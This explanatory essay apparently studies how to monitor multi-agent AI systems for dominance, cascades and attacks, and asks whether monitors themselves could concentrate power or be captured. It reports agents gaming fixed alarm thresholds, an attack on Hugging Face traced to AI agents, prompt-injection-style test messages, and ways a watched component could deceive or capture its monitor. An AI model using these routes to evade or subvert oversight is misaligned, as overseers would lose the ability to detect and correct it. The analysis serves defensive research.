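Evaluators who could combine records from several AI companies would still have to find one component's growing control among millions of ordinary exchanges. A monitoring layer would do this in six steps, and other parties hold much of the data it needs. On the three-company grid, the steps would look like this:

| Step | What the monitor needs | Who holds it |
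|---|---|---|
| Identify the agents | Each agent's identity and legal owner | The grid operator and company registries |
| Log their interactions | Offers, messages, tool calls and sensor readings, with times | The trading platform for offers, the sensor firms for readings, each company for the rest |
| Build the interaction graph | Logs that match up, ownership records and supply contracts | Several parties, with no common collection |
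| Compute risk indicators | The graph and a record of normal behaviour | The monitor, once it has the logs |
| Raise an alarm | A threshold, and staff who can investigate | The monitor |
| Intervene | Authority over agents, the platform or ownership | The operator, each company for its own agent, a competition authority for mergers |

### Knowing who did what

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) describes most of these steps. The researchers start from the possibility that general intelligence will first appear in a network of specialised agents that use one another's skills, rather than in a single agent. They propose that agents trade inside a controlled market with monitored connections to the outside world.

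Every agent, including those created by other agents, would need a cryptographic identifier that nobody else can forge to enter the market. A central directory would link each identifier to the verified legal identity of the agent's owner. If Company A registered fifty agents, the monitor could then count them as belonging to one owner. If it registered them through fifty shell companies, the common owner would be harder to detect, because the directory would be only as accurate as the company records it relies on.

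The monitor also needs a log that nobody can alter undetected. Tomašev and colleagues suggest a ledger in which each entry contains a short mathematical fingerprint of the one before, so a change to an old entry would create a mismatch. Reid and colleagues would leave the records with the companies. Each company would sign the log of its own agents' actions, and a shared identity system would let investigators link the logs. A signature proves only that the company vouched for the record, not that the action happened. A message missing from one agent's log might still appear in the other agent's, which is a good reason to collect both.

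Tomašev and colleagues want logs to include prompts, tool calls and the state of the agent's surroundings, because outputs alone are not enough. If an agent offers to sell no power this afternoon, for example, an investigator can learn little from that offer without the wind reading the agent had at the time. Companies are likely to resist handing over some of this information, since it would reveal how their agents work.

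### From a map to a warning

With matching logs, the monitor can draw the interaction graph and look for components that many others depend on. Tomašev and colleagues would also search the graph for tight clusters of agents that are becoming more capable as they gather resources and coordinate more closely. Methods for finding such clusters come from research on human social networks. Agents are harder to follow than people because their owners can delete, restart or copy them, and agents can create their own helpers.

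The earlier measures of dominance, such as voting power and position in the graph, could serve as risk indicators. For payments, Stein suggests tracking agents' share of all transactions, their concentration in particular markets or hours, correlations in their behaviour, and early signs of stress in the payment system. Someone would still have to decide which levels of these indicators are dangerous, and Stein thinks this requires a separate risk model for each sector.

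Some of the most useful evidence never passes between agents. When Company A buys the weather sensors, the graph gains an ownership link that monitoring only the agents' traffic would miss. A clerk could find the purchase in a morning by checking company filings. Traffic might later show the effect, for instance if A's offers began to change a few minutes before new readings reached B and C.

Participants can game any fixed threshold. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being useful once people treat it as a target. If A's agent knows that withholding 100 megawatts triggers an inquiry, it can withhold 99 every evening. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want thresholds that change over time and are unknown to participants, and compare this with financial audits.

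The comparison supports a narrower kind of secrecy than they propose. Auditors don't announce which invoices they will check, but the accounting rules are public. The operator could likewise publish its rule against manipulating prices and keep the tests for it secret. A secret threshold for an automatic penalty is harder to defend, since B couldn't know how to stay within it or whether the operator applied the same one to A. Stock exchanges publish the thresholds at which they halt trading. US markets pause for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 index falls 7 per cent in a day, which works partly because no ordinary trader can keep the index's fall just under that limit.

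### Why an error-spread factor of 1 is critical

One indicator does have a natural threshold. Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026), in *The CASE Framework*, apply a different discipline to each scale of AI use, from control theory for a single agent to the engineering of large computer systems for a whole fleet. For groups of interacting agents, they define an error-spread factor:

$$k = \mathbb{E}[\text{secondary failures per failure}]$$

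This is the average number of further errors that one error triggers, much like the reproduction number of an epidemic. Suppose an agent makes a mistake in a market with thousands of agents. On average it causes $k$ further mistakes, which cause $k^2$ more, and so on. If $k$ is below 1, the expected total is finite:

$$1 + k + k^2 + k^3 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-k}$$

With $k = 0.5$, the average cascade contains two errors, including the first. With $k = 0.9$ it contains 10, and with $k = 0.99$ it contains 100. At $k = 1$, each error causes one more on average, and the expected total has no limit. Above 1, each round tends to be larger than the last until the cascade runs out of agents or someone stops it. At $k = 1.2$, the twentieth round would contain about 38 errors. A small change in how closely agents depend on one another can therefore affect the size of a cascade much more when $k$ is near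 1 than when it is near 0.2.

Telukunta and colleagues recommend keeping $k$ below 1 even under the heaviest load. They also recommend tracking the size of each cascade, because a few very large ones can be an early warning while the average still looks healthy.

Measuring $k$ requires knowing which error caused which, and shared inputs make that difficult. When the faulty weather station misled all three agents, the errors looked contagious, but no agent had passed its error to another, so cutting the links between the companies would not have helped. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026), a mathematical study of agents built on a common model, similarly concludes that dividing agents into separate groups helps against contagion, but only preventing the original failure or removing the shared exposure lowers the risk they all have in common.

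The factor measures fragility rather than dominance, since a cascade may benefit nobody. Calculating it separately for each source would show more about dominance. If errors in the weather feed nearly always spread to all three companies and errors by B's agent never do, that would suggest the companies depend more on the feed than on B's agent.

Few organisations seem to be doing any of this. Telukunta and colleagues examined the documentation of 22 tools for running AI agents and found that three partly covered interactions between agents and none fully covered them. They found no controls for such interactions in public accounts of 35 corporate deployments. They graded both groups against their own list of controls and counted anything undisclosed as absent, so the second result may reflect what companies publish more than what they do. That is less likely for the first result, because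 vendors have good reason to advertise what their tools can do.

### A prototype that reads messages

In *Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems*, Gosmar and Dahl (2026) built and tested a detector for individual messages. Their design is separate from the similarly named Sentinel System. Sentinel agents read what other agents send and report anything suspicious to a Coordinator agent, which sets the policy and can quarantine the sender.

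A sentinel can sit beside one agent, at a gateway that every message must pass through, or outside the message path as a listener. A gateway can stop a harmful message before delivery, but it slows traffic and may become a single point of failure. A listener monitors every message without delaying it, but raises an alarm only after the message has arrived.

Gosmar and Dahl built a listener for three agents that plan a trip. The language model Grok 4.7 wrote 1,000 test messages, half of them attacks such as hidden instructions, attempts to extract private data and false claims. The harmless half included deliberately awkward cases, such as messages that quote an attack to discuss it. Two people independently labelled a sample of 100 messages as attacks or harmless, and each agreed with the intended label on at least 98.

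The prototype combined three kinds of detector: four text patterns typical of attacks, a check for bursts and repeated probing, and a language model that scored each message for risk. Gosmar and Dahl tried two small language models that run on a laptop.

| Detector | Attacks caught (of 500) | False alarms (of 500) |
|---|---|---|
| Text patterns alone | 130 | 50 |
| Gemma 4 12B alone | 419 | 57 |
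| Gemma 4 12B with both other checks | 419 | 84 |
| Qwen3 8B alone | 217 | 11 |
| Qwen3 8B with both other checks | 276 | 58 |

Adding the simpler checks helped Qwen3, which raised few alarms, but only increased Gemma 4's false alarms. Much of the gap between the two models came from their alarm thresholds. When Gosmar and Dahl tuned Qwen3's threshold on half of the messages, its detection rate on the other half rose from 40 to 69 per cent, while its false alarm rate rose only from 1.6 to 4.1 per cent.

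Gemma 4 caught all 180 easy attacks but only 93 of the 135 hard ones. It also took about 9.5 seconds per message, which is acceptable for a listener but far too slow for a gateway on a busy market.

A second test used 100 longer conversations, 50 of them hostile. The check for bursts and repetition caught 40 of the hostile ones, but it also flagged all 25 harmless conversations in which someone had a legitimate reason to repeat a question. An agent on the grid that keeps requesting the current price would probably trigger it constantly.

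These results are useful for screening messages, but a language model wrote the attacks, and another language model may recognise such attacks more easily than human ones. Gosmar and Dahl did not test whether the prototype could detect collusion. The experiment also provides no evidence about dominance, which a component could gain through many exchanges that are each polite and lawful.

### Ten thousand alarms a day

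Half of the messages in the main test were attacks. On a working grid hardly any would be, so a larger share of alarms would be false. Suppose the agents of a large grid exchange 10 million messages a day, 10 of them harmful. Suppose also that the operator's detector is much better than Gosmar and Dahl's, catching 99 per cent of harmful messages and wrongly flagging only 0.1 per cent of the rest.

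The detector catches 9.9 harmful messages on an average day. It also flags 0.1 per cent of 9,999,990 harmless ones, or almost exactly 10,000. The chance that any given alarm is real is therefore

$$\frac{9.9}{9.9 + 9{,}999.99} \approx 0.001$$

The operator gets about 10,000 alarms a day, of which about 10 are real. If each takes five minutes to investigate, checking them all would take more than 800 hours a day, or the full shifts of about a hundred people. If the software instead suspended an agent at every alarm, it would interrupt legitimate business about 1,000 times for each harmful message.

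A higher catch rate would barely help, because the false alarms come from the large number of harmless messages. Half of the alarms would be real only if the detector wrongly flagged no more than one harmless message in a million. At Gemma 4's false-alarm rate of 11.4 per cent, the operator would get more than a million false alarms a day. The rate on ordinary traffic would probably be lower, since the test included many awkward cases. But at 9.5 seconds per message, reading everything would still take about 1,100 laptops running continuously.

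A second detector can help if it makes different mistakes. If it were as accurate as the first and its errors were fully independent, it would dismiss all but about 10 of the 10,000 false alarms and keep nearly all the real ones, leaving about 20 cases for people to examine. If both detectors ran on the same language model, they would tend to misclassify the same messages, and the second would dismiss far fewer false alarms.

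Checking for dominance should raise fewer false alarms because there are fewer things to check. A monitor that examined 50 components once a week would make 2,600 checks a year and, at the same 0.1 per cent error rate, raise about three false alarms. However, the actual error rate is hard to estimate because there are hardly any confirmed cases of one component taking over a collective system, whereas a message detector can be trained on thousands of known attacks.

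### What the monitor could do about it

Tomašev and colleagues propose circuit breakers for problems that develop quickly. Triggers might include a sudden rise in transactions between agents, one group controlling an unusual share of computing power, or a burst of newly created tools. Depending on the severity, the market could raise the cost of each transaction, limit how often particular agents may act, or pause all non-essential activity. After a pause, someone would analyse and classify the anomaly and, if necessary, contain it before full operation resumed.

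Automated trading contributed to the Flash Crash of 2010, which briefly erased roughly a trillion dollars from US share values. Reid and colleagues cite this crash and suggest, besides circuit breakers, a compulsory delay between an agent's decision and the transaction, so that others have time to react. On the power grid, a one-minute delay might do no harm in the market for tomorrow's electricity, but it could be dangerous when a plant has just failed and a battery must replace its output.

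Telukunta and colleagues propose dividing agents into isolated cells with breakers between them, so that a cascade can't spread beyond the cell where it starts. This works only if the breakers cover every route. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* warns that a compromised agent can also persuade others through what it tells them, so separating the technical connections may not contain a cascade. Stopping an agent may not end its work either. Tomašev and colleagues point out that stopping an agent reliably requires tracking every task it has passed to others.

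Circuit breakers are poorly suited to dominance that builds up over months. A's purchase of the weather sensors causes no burst of activity, and A would still own them after a pause in trading. The operator needs to reduce the others' dependence on A. It could first compare the timing of A's offers with that of the readings. If A appeared to be using the data early, the operator could require it to release every reading to all three companies at the same moment. If A refused, the operator could buy readings from another source and ask the competition authority to examine the purchase of the sensors. That examination could take years, so a second weather feed is probably the most valuable of these measures, and the operator could arrange it before anyone had done anything wrong.

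### The blackout of August 2003

All six steps assume the monitor is working. Shortly after 4 p.m. on 14 August 2003, the power failed across much of the north-eastern United States and Ontario. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) is the official account of the causes. Its earlier *Interim Report* (2003) estimated that 50 million people lived in the affected area, and parts of the United States had no power for two days.

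The trouble began in Ohio, where the alarm function in the control-room software of the utility FirstEnergy failed early in the afternoon without giving any sign. Three of the company's high-voltage lines then sagged into trees and switched off, but the control room received no alarm. The operators did not know that the alarm system was down (The Register, 2004), and the final report lists this silent failure among the direct causes of the blackout.

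A regional organisation, the Midwest Independent System Operator, was supposed to provide a wider view. One of its programs estimated the state of the whole network from measurements, and another predicted what would happen if any one part failed. When the estimate did not match the real network that day, an analyst switched off the first program's automatic runs to fix the problem, then forgot to switch them on again. The program was not in proper use for most of the afternoon.

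Operators can mistake a monitor's silence for a sign that the system is healthy, especially when the monitor has been reliable for years. FirstEnergy's operators made this mistake when their alarm failed. A second monitor didn't help, because it was out of action at the same time for an unrelated reason. Monitors of AI agents can be silent for equally ordinary reasons. OpenAI took about a week to trace the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face to its own agents, and its system for monitoring models' reasoning was not running on the tests concerned. Staff who receive 10,000 alarms a day may also start to ignore them and miss real problems.

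One remedy is for the monitor to send a regular signal that it is running, so that a separate device can raise an alarm when the signal stops. That would catch a crashed program but not one that runs normally on false data. Telukunta and colleagues also recommend drills in which staff stop agents or feed them corrupted results to see whether the safeguards respond. The grid operator could insert a false weather reading into a test copy of the market once a month and check that somebody notices.

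### Nobody in a position to watch

The example grid has an operator that can demand logs, run drills and suspend agents. Reid and colleagues conclude that in open environments, which have no common rules, "neither the vantage point nor the operator" for such monitoring exists by default.

The process fails there at the first step. A company can issue identities to its own agents but has little reason to issue them to anyone else's, and many people run agents on their own machines. Technical standards for agent identities exist, but there is no issuer that everyone trusts, comparable to Let's Encrypt, the free service that helped make encrypted websites nearly universal. Without reliable identities, investigators can't join one party's logs to another's, and an interaction graph would show many agents with no known owner.

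Intervention is no easier than detection, because a failure can spread through several registries and marketplaces, and no operator can halt it alone. Reid and colleagues found that no standards body had brought the operators together to agree on a joint halt. It is also unclear whether the law would protect an operator that triggered such a halt and interrupted thousands of businesses.

Organisations could volunteer to pool their records, or statisticians could estimate the wider pattern from the visible part. These partial methods might work, but Reid and colleagues describe them as being at an early stage. Voluntary pooling is weak against dominance because a component that is trying to gain control has the least reason to take part. Reid and colleagues also warn that population-scale monitoring will be cheaper to build while open environments are still forming, and may be impossible to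 add once many agents depend on them.

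## Whether the monitor would itself concentrate power

Anyone who builds a monitor while open environments are still forming also has to decide early how much power it should have. A global monitor strong enough to prevent every takeover might amount to a takeover itself. The argument runs as follows:

- An effective global monitor must see nearly everything the components do.
- It must be able to stop any of them.
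- Whoever can do both can control the whole system.
- The monitor therefore becomes the dominant component.

### How much a monitor has to see

Ashby's law of requisite variety seems to support the claim that a monitor must match whatever it watches. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), Ashby treated regulation as a game played on a table. A disturbance picks a row, the regulator answers by picking a column, and the cell where they meet is the outcome. On the example grid, the operator wants supply to equal demand:

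| Disturbance | Add 100 megawatts | Do nothing | Cut 100 megawatts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plant fails | balanced | 100 short | 200 short |
| Nothing happens | 100 over | balanced | 100 short |
| The wind rises | 200 over | 100 over | balanced |

With all three responses, the operator can always balance the grid. If it loses the ability to cut output, it has no good answer when the wind rises. For any table in which a given response leads to a different outcome for each disturbance, the law states that

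$$V_O \geq \frac{V_D}{V_R}$$

Here $V_D$ is the number of disturbances, $V_R$ is the number of responses, and $V_O$ is the number of different outcomes that remain even when the regulator responds as well as possible. Three disturbances and two responses leave at least two outcomes, only one of which can be balance. The operator also needs information about which disturbance has occurred.

But the law doesn't require a monitor to be as complex as the whole system. If the grid can tolerate an error of 100 megawatts, the operator doesn't need to act in any of the three cases. A breaker on a transmission line has only two states, closed and open, yet it protects the line against thousands of possible causes of overload. Opening it has the same result whatever the cause, so the condition behind the formula doesn't hold. However, opening the breaker to save the line may also cut off power to a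 town.

A monitor therefore needs separate responses only for dangers that call for different treatment, and it needs only enough information to tell those dangers apart. Company filings, for example, are enough to show who owns the weather sensors.

Nobody has a complete list of the ways a component could gain dominance. A component that seeks control will look for a route the monitor doesn't cover, and each new route gives the monitor more to watch. A monitor meant to prevent all takeovers would have to see nearly everything. A monitor limited to five known routes could see less, but it would miss a takeover by any other route.

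### From stopping to controlling

Some takeovers can be ended without stopping any component. If Company A has bought the weather sensors that B and C rely on, a second weather feed frees B and C from A's control, and A's agent can keep trading. But in an attack like the one on Hugging Face, somebody has to cut the agents off quickly.

A monitor with the authority to stop every company may also be unable to use it against A, because disconnecting a company that large could black out the grid. B and C could be disconnected without that risk. The monitor would then control the weaker companies but not the strongest, which could make A more dominant than before.

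The power to stop an agent becomes the power to direct it when the monitor can make threats. An operator free to disconnect anyone can tell B to lower its prices or lose its connection. A breaker that trips at a published limit can't be used this way, because nobody can offer to spare B in return for a favour. Much of the danger therefore comes from the monitor's discretion over whom to disconnect. Even a monitor with wide discretion does not dominate if the companies can appeal its orders and replace it.

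### Bostrom's case for accepting the risk

In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom grants that a monitor with both powers would be dangerous, but gives a reason to consider one anyway. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put any back. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He hypothesises that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world becomes much better at policing individuals and governing states. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population.

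Nuclear weapons need materials that are hard to obtain. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made one from glass, metal and a battery. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would use such a weapon whatever the punishment, which would mean over 8,000 people today.

He considers other remedies and finds them inadequate. Halting all invention is hardly realistic and would itself be a catastrophe. Censorship fails when someone rediscovers the secret. Halving the number of people who want mass destruction might lower the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because a few such people could be enough to cause it. That leaves policing that stops nearly every attempt in advance, and a global authority that can make every state take part.

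Bostrom illustrates the policing with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and AI software interprets the recordings as they arrive. If the software detects something suspicious, an officer at a monitoring station looks at the pictures and can question the wearer or send a police unit. Other people and software watch the officers. He calculates that the system would cost about 140 dollars per person a year, less than 1 per cent of the world's economic output.

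Bostrom also argues that waiting to build a monitoring system is risky, because it would take years to build, while instructions for a weapon could spread in days. A government could build the system beforehand and leave most of it unused, but he acknowledges that a later government could then use it to turn totalitarian at once.

Bostrom has substantial reservations. Surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and push everyone towards bland conformity, and if a harmful ideology captured a world government, there might be no rival left to show a better way. He calls his argument a pro tanto reason for surveillance, meaning that other reasons may outweigh it, and he gives no overall verdict, which readers often miss. When a commenter objected that *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, a critical forum essay, treated surveillance as Bostrom's plan, the essay's author conceded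 that some of the wording was sloppy.

A second forum essay, *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, disputes the premises, arguing that few people want to cause a global catastrophe and that continued technological development is not guaranteed. The rarity of such people matters a great deal if an attack needs a team, but less if one person can do enough damage. Bostrom says that the strength of his reason depends on how probable the hypothesis is, and nobody has a reliable way to estimate that.

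Even if Bostrom is right, his argument gives limited support to a monitor against dominance. His panopticon is designed to find any of many weak actors who might do terrible harm, while dominance comes from one strong actor. He doubts that domestic surveillance would help against danger from powerful states, and thinks it might make conflict between them worse. His reasoning would apply to AI agents if they gave any user the means of mass destruction, but it does not justify reading every offer on an electricity market.

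### Rule that nobody could end

In "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter published in 2008, the economist Bryan Caplan considered what might make a tyranny permanent. He noted that the totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century didn't last. Stalin and Mao died, and their successors were less committed to the system. People in these regimes could also compare their lives with those in freer and richer countries. Caplan feared that technology could solve the problem of succession, for instance by extending a ruler's life, and that a world government would leave no freer countries for comparison.

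He guessed that there was a 5 per cent chance of a totalitarian world government arising within a thousand years and lasting at least another thousand. He put the chance at 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries did not fall, and at 25 per cent if it fell to one. The gap between these guesses shows how much he relied on the existence of other countries.

A global monitor of AI systems could concentrate power without being a world government. If the monitor is software, it doesn't age or need a successor, and if it covers everyone, no unmonitored country remains for comparison. One commenter on the night-watchman proposal raised a similar objection, calling a global body with a monopoly on violence "alarmingly close to global authoritarianism" and pointing out that it would need enough surveillance to prevent attempts to overthrow it. Getting better at detecting conspiracies would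 also make the body harder to remove if it turned out badly.

Whether a monitor is worth having depends on how much it changes the probability of each danger. Suppose it would cut the chance of devastation over the next thousand years from 10 per cent to 2, and that permanent tyranny would be equally bad. The monitor is then worth having only if it adds less than 8 percentage points to the chance of tyranny. A monitor that led to a single world state would fail this test on Caplan's figures, because he puts the chance of tyranny under such a state 20 points above his overall estimate. It would pass if it cut the chance of devastation from 50 per cent to 10, since that 40-point reduction would outweigh the added risk of tyranny.

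Bostrom has a good reply to those who would rather build nothing, which is that a carefully limited project begun in calm times might prevent a worse one begun in panic after a disaster. That supports working out the limits now, but not beginning with universal surveillance.

### A record of every order

The Consolidated Audit Trail is a database that records nearly everything participants do in US stock and options markets. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates those markets, required it after the flash crash of 2010. Software with many different owners does much of the trading, so the database is a useful test of the argument that a monitor would itself concentrate power.

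In *Declawing The CAT* (February 2025), SEC commissioner Caroline Crenshaw wrote that regulators took nearly five months to explain the crash and still don't know who was harmed. The electronic forms that brokers filled in for regulators listed completed trades but left out changed or cancelled orders, which made it hard to detect spoofing, where a trader moves the price by placing orders they intend to cancel. The audit trail records each order from origin to execution or cancellation, and links the steps into one history even when the order passes through several brokers and exchanges.

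The SEC adopted the rule in 2012, but the exchanges did not report the system complete until July 2024. According to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026), the original plan assumed 58 billion records a day. In 2024 the database took in about 610 billion events per trading day, or 154 trillion over the year.

No other source gives regulators order-level information across all the markets. CNA's *Wall Street regulator proposes to take control of market surveillance tool* reports that the SEC has cited the data in prosecuting an alleged 47-million-dollar scheme to trade ahead of other people's orders. FINRA (2026), the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, considers the database essential to oversight. This is decent evidence that the data are useful, but it comes mainly from the bodies that use them, and one prosecution reveals little about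 how much manipulation the system deters.

The original design called for customers' names, birth dates and social security numbers. The American Securities Association, a trade group, argued that collecting them violated the constitutional right to privacy. The House Financial Services Committee (2026) told the SEC's chairman that the database's personal data, security and funding had long worried members of Congress. The SEC let the exchanges drop social security numbers in 2020 and most names and addresses in 2025. In January 2026 it removed the remaining requirements to collect such data and allowed the exchanges to delete what they had already stored.

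Crenshaw objected in 2025 that the SEC was "wiping away the fingerprints from the scene of the crime". Regulators can still use a code to follow one customer across brokers, but they have to ask the brokers for the person's name. This slows investigations, but it also prevents an official from simply looking up a political opponent's trades. The SEC has asked the public how to prevent staff from targeting people out of personal, competitive or political hostility.

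Money caused at least as much trouble as privacy. In 2016 the SEC expected the database to cost about 56 million dollars a year, but the first budget for 2025 was more than 248 million. Cuts reduced the 2026 budget to about 156 million. In July 2025 a federal appeals court struck down the funding plan in a case brought by the trading firm Citadel Securities and a trade group. The court put its decision on hold so that the SEC could analyse the economics, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC to Reduce Audit Trail Funding Costs After Citadel Court Win* (2025). The SEC's *Order Approving an Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2026) put a revised plan in place in March, and opponents challenged it in the same court within days.

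A separate lawsuit in Texas challenges the SEC's authority to require the database at all. In February 2026 the judge extended a pause in that case until mid-July. The appeals court's ruling was about funding, so it didn't settle whether a regulator may watch an entire market.

The exchanges and FINRA own the database jointly, and each has one vote even if several exchanges belong to the same company. FINRA complained in 2025 that four groups of affiliated exchanges held 21 of the 27 votes and could impose costs on everyone else. The securities firms also wanted a different owner, and their trade group, SIFMA, asked the regulator to take over in *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT*.

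On 20 November 2026, the SEC proposed to take control of the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT). Exchanges and brokers would report to the SEC or a contractor it chose. Congress would fund the system, and the government would recover the money through fees on the exchanges. National Law Review's *Letting the CAT in* explains that the SEC thinks the system is difficult to run because its governance is spread across 29 owners. The public has until 25 January 2027 to comment, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026). In August, Accounting Today's *SEC weighs direct funding of Consolidated Audit Trail* reported that changes were unlikely before late 2027.

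The audit trail is good evidence that seeing nearly everything in a market isn't enough to control it. The database can't halt a trade, and the SEC, which has enforcement powers, needs money from Congress and has to obey the courts. Critics of the audit trail got names removed from the database, cut its budget and won in court while it was running. A global monitor would have no such court or legislature above it unless states created one.

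The proposal of November 2026 is less reassuring. Joint ownership was expensive and left nobody clearly responsible, so even many of the firms under observation preferred a single owner. Control could move towards the centre without anyone seizing power. If AI companies set up a shared monitor, the same complaints could lead them to favour a single owner too.

### Four ways to limit the monitor

The simplest limit is to let the monitor observe but not intervene. It then can't cut anyone off. Someone else has to act on its findings, which is slower, but the delay matters little when dominance builds up over months. However, the information it collects also gives it power. J. Edgar Hoover ran the FBI and its predecessor for 48 years, and politicians feared him largely because of the files he kept on them. A monitor that knew every company's trading strategy could put pressure on those companies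 in the same way. Observation alone is much safer if the monitor must publish its findings, because it can't blackmail anyone with information that is already public.

An expiry date forces the monitor's supporters to make their case again. The record of such dates is mixed. Congress set an expiry date for 16 surveillance provisions of the Patriot Act of 2001. It made 14 of them permanent in 2006 and renewed the other two several times before they lapsed in 2020. An expiry date works only if someone outside the monitor decides whether to renew it and can manage without the monitor. Goertzel's AI Nanny would meet neither condition, because it would run the world until it handed over control itself.

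Under Ashby's law, a monitor with few goals needs few responses, so a narrow mandate is more practical than it first appears. But a written mandate can be expanded. The audit trail's rules limit its use to regulation, for example, but a later government could rewrite them. Data that nobody collects are harder to misuse, so removing investors' names protects them better than promising not to look at the names. A narrow monitor will still miss dangers its designers didn't foresee, so someone must be able to widen its mandate without the monitor influencing the decision.

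Public access to the data would let outsiders check the monitor's conclusions and would end its information advantage. The SEC has asked whether it should release audit-trail data to market participants when it writes new rules, and how much it should aggregate the data first. Releasing everything could expose firms' trading strategies, and the largest firms would be best able to analyse 154 trillion events. On the grid, publishing every offer and message might help Company A more than B or C.

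The SEC also asked whether to publish how many officials use the database and for what purposes. This seems the better kind of openness for a monitor of AI systems. If the grid operator had to publish how often it searched each company's records, and why, B could learn that the operator was investigating it every week while leaving A alone.

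## Whether the watched component could capture the monitor

An operator that searches B's records every week but never A's may have better evidence against B. It may also have made a mistake, A may have deceived it, or it may be working for A. Only the last case is capture, in which the monitor serves the component it should be watching.

Broken, deceived and captured monitors need different remedies. When FirstEnergy's alarm failed in 2003, nobody gained from the control room's ignorance, and working software would have solved the problem. A deceived monitor is still trying to report accurately but has false information, for instance because A has altered the weather readings. Independent readings would correct its findings. A captured monitor would find a reason to ignore those readings. One test for capture is therefore to give the monitor good evidence against A and see whether its reports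 change.

A single missed warning looks the same from outside in all three cases. A run of mistakes is more informative, because honest errors should sometimes hurt A. If errors favoured each of the three companies equally often, the chance that five in a row would all favour A is 1 in 243. Such a run would be good evidence against bad luck, but it wouldn't distinguish a captured monitor from an honest one that A keeps deceiving.

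### Four routes to the monitor

Money and careers are the most familiar means of capture, and A doesn't have to offer a bribe. An analyst at the operator may hope for a better-paid job at A, and a monitoring firm that A pays may fear losing the contract. In 2000, Arthur Andersen earned about 25 million dollars for auditing the energy company Enron and another 27 million for other work for the company. Andersen approved accounts that concealed much of Enron's debt, and Enron collapsed in 2001.

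A monitor can also depend on A's data or sensors. The operator needs weather readings all day to balance the grid. If A owns the sensors, the operator's staff may decide not to investigate A's market power because they don't want to quarrel with their supplier. Owners can set conditions on access too, as OpenAI did when it limited the outside review of the Hugging Face attack to seven days in July. Such conditions are much weaker than capture, but investigators who will need permission again have a reason to avoid offending the owner.

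The third route is dependence on A's models or computing infrastructure. Suppose the operator's detectors use a language model that A supplies and run in A's data centre. A could raise the price, withdraw the service, or release a new version that flags fewer of A's own offers. Suppliers update their models for many innocent reasons, so the operator would struggle to prove that A had weakened the detectors on purpose.

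Finally, A or an agent acting for it could break into the monitor's systems and change what the monitor records or reports.

Honest staff who depend on A can drift into serving it by avoiding one awkward inquiry after another. Unlike bribery, this doesn't require people to agree on something they know is wrong, and a search for secret payments would miss it.

### Regulation that serves the regulated

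Economists have studied capture mostly in government agencies. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), University of Chicago economist George Stigler challenged the view that governments regulate industries mainly to protect the public. He argued that an industry usually acquires its regulation, which then operates mainly for the industry's benefit. The article became the standard reference on regulatory capture, although Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler never used the phrase in it.

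Even the largest company can't lawfully compel people as the state can, so companies gain by getting the state to use this power for them. Stigler thought industries usually prefer protection from new rivals to cash from the state, because the cash would attract newcomers who would share it. When he wrote, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed US airlines, had not allowed any new major carrier since its creation in 1938.

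The public often tolerates such rules because each person loses little. Suppose a rule costs a million households two dollars each and earns Company A one million dollars. The company will pay lobbyists to defend the rule, but few households will spend an evening fighting over two dollars.

Stigler also examined the weight limits that US states imposed on trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking freight from the railways. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Across the country, limits were higher in states where farmers owned more trucks, roads were better, and railways hauled freight over long distances, which made trucks weaker competitors. These three factors explained about half of the variation between states for four-wheel trucks, but only a quarter for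 six-wheel trucks. This is decent evidence that organised interests influenced the rules, but not that they controlled regulation in general.

A critique in ProMarket calls Stigler's best-known line an overclaim. Another ProMarket piece, *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (2022), accepts that political distortion is widespread but denies that regulation is always worse than the problem it addresses. Later events also weakened Stigler's airline example. Congress opened the air routes to competition in 1978, although most of the large airlines had opposed it, and later abolished the board that had regulated them. An agency that has served an industry for forty years can still lose its power if a higher authority is able to remove it.

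The economist Sam Peltzman has defended a milder version. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), he points out that even rules that improve health or safety can weaken competition, because large firms can afford to comply more easily than small ones. A captured monitor can therefore look strict. Company A might welcome an expensive yearly audit of every agent on the register, since A could afford it and a newcomer might not. Anyone looking for signs of capture should check both whether the monitor is lenient with A and who gets onto the register.

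### What it costs to buy silence

Stigler explained why industries want to influence regulators, but he treated the state largely as a single body. Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, a 1985 working paper published as a journal article in 1986, separated the supervisor from the authority it reports to. In the model, a principal wants the truth, an agent does the work, and a supervisor sometimes finds evidence about the agent. The supervisor can hide this evidence but can't forge it. If hiding the evidence benefits the agent, the agent and supervisor can make a deal that harms the principal.

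On the example grid, the principal could be a public regulator, the supervisor is the monitor, and the agent is Company A. Suppose the monitor has found proof that A dominates the market, and A would gain 100 if nobody else learned of it. A therefore offers the monitor a side payment, such as money, a job or a favour. Because the two must keep the payment secret, only 60 per cent of its value reaches the monitor.

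If the regulator pays the monitor 50 for reporting the proof, A can offer 90. The monitor receives 54, which is 4 more than it would earn by reporting, and A is still 10 better off. If the reward is 61, A would have to spend almost 102 to match it, which is more than silence is worth. In general, the reward $R$ must satisfy

$$R > kG$$

where $G$ is the agent's gain from silence and $k$ is the share of a side payment that reaches the monitor. Here $kG = 0.6 \times 100 = 60$, so the reward must exceed 60.

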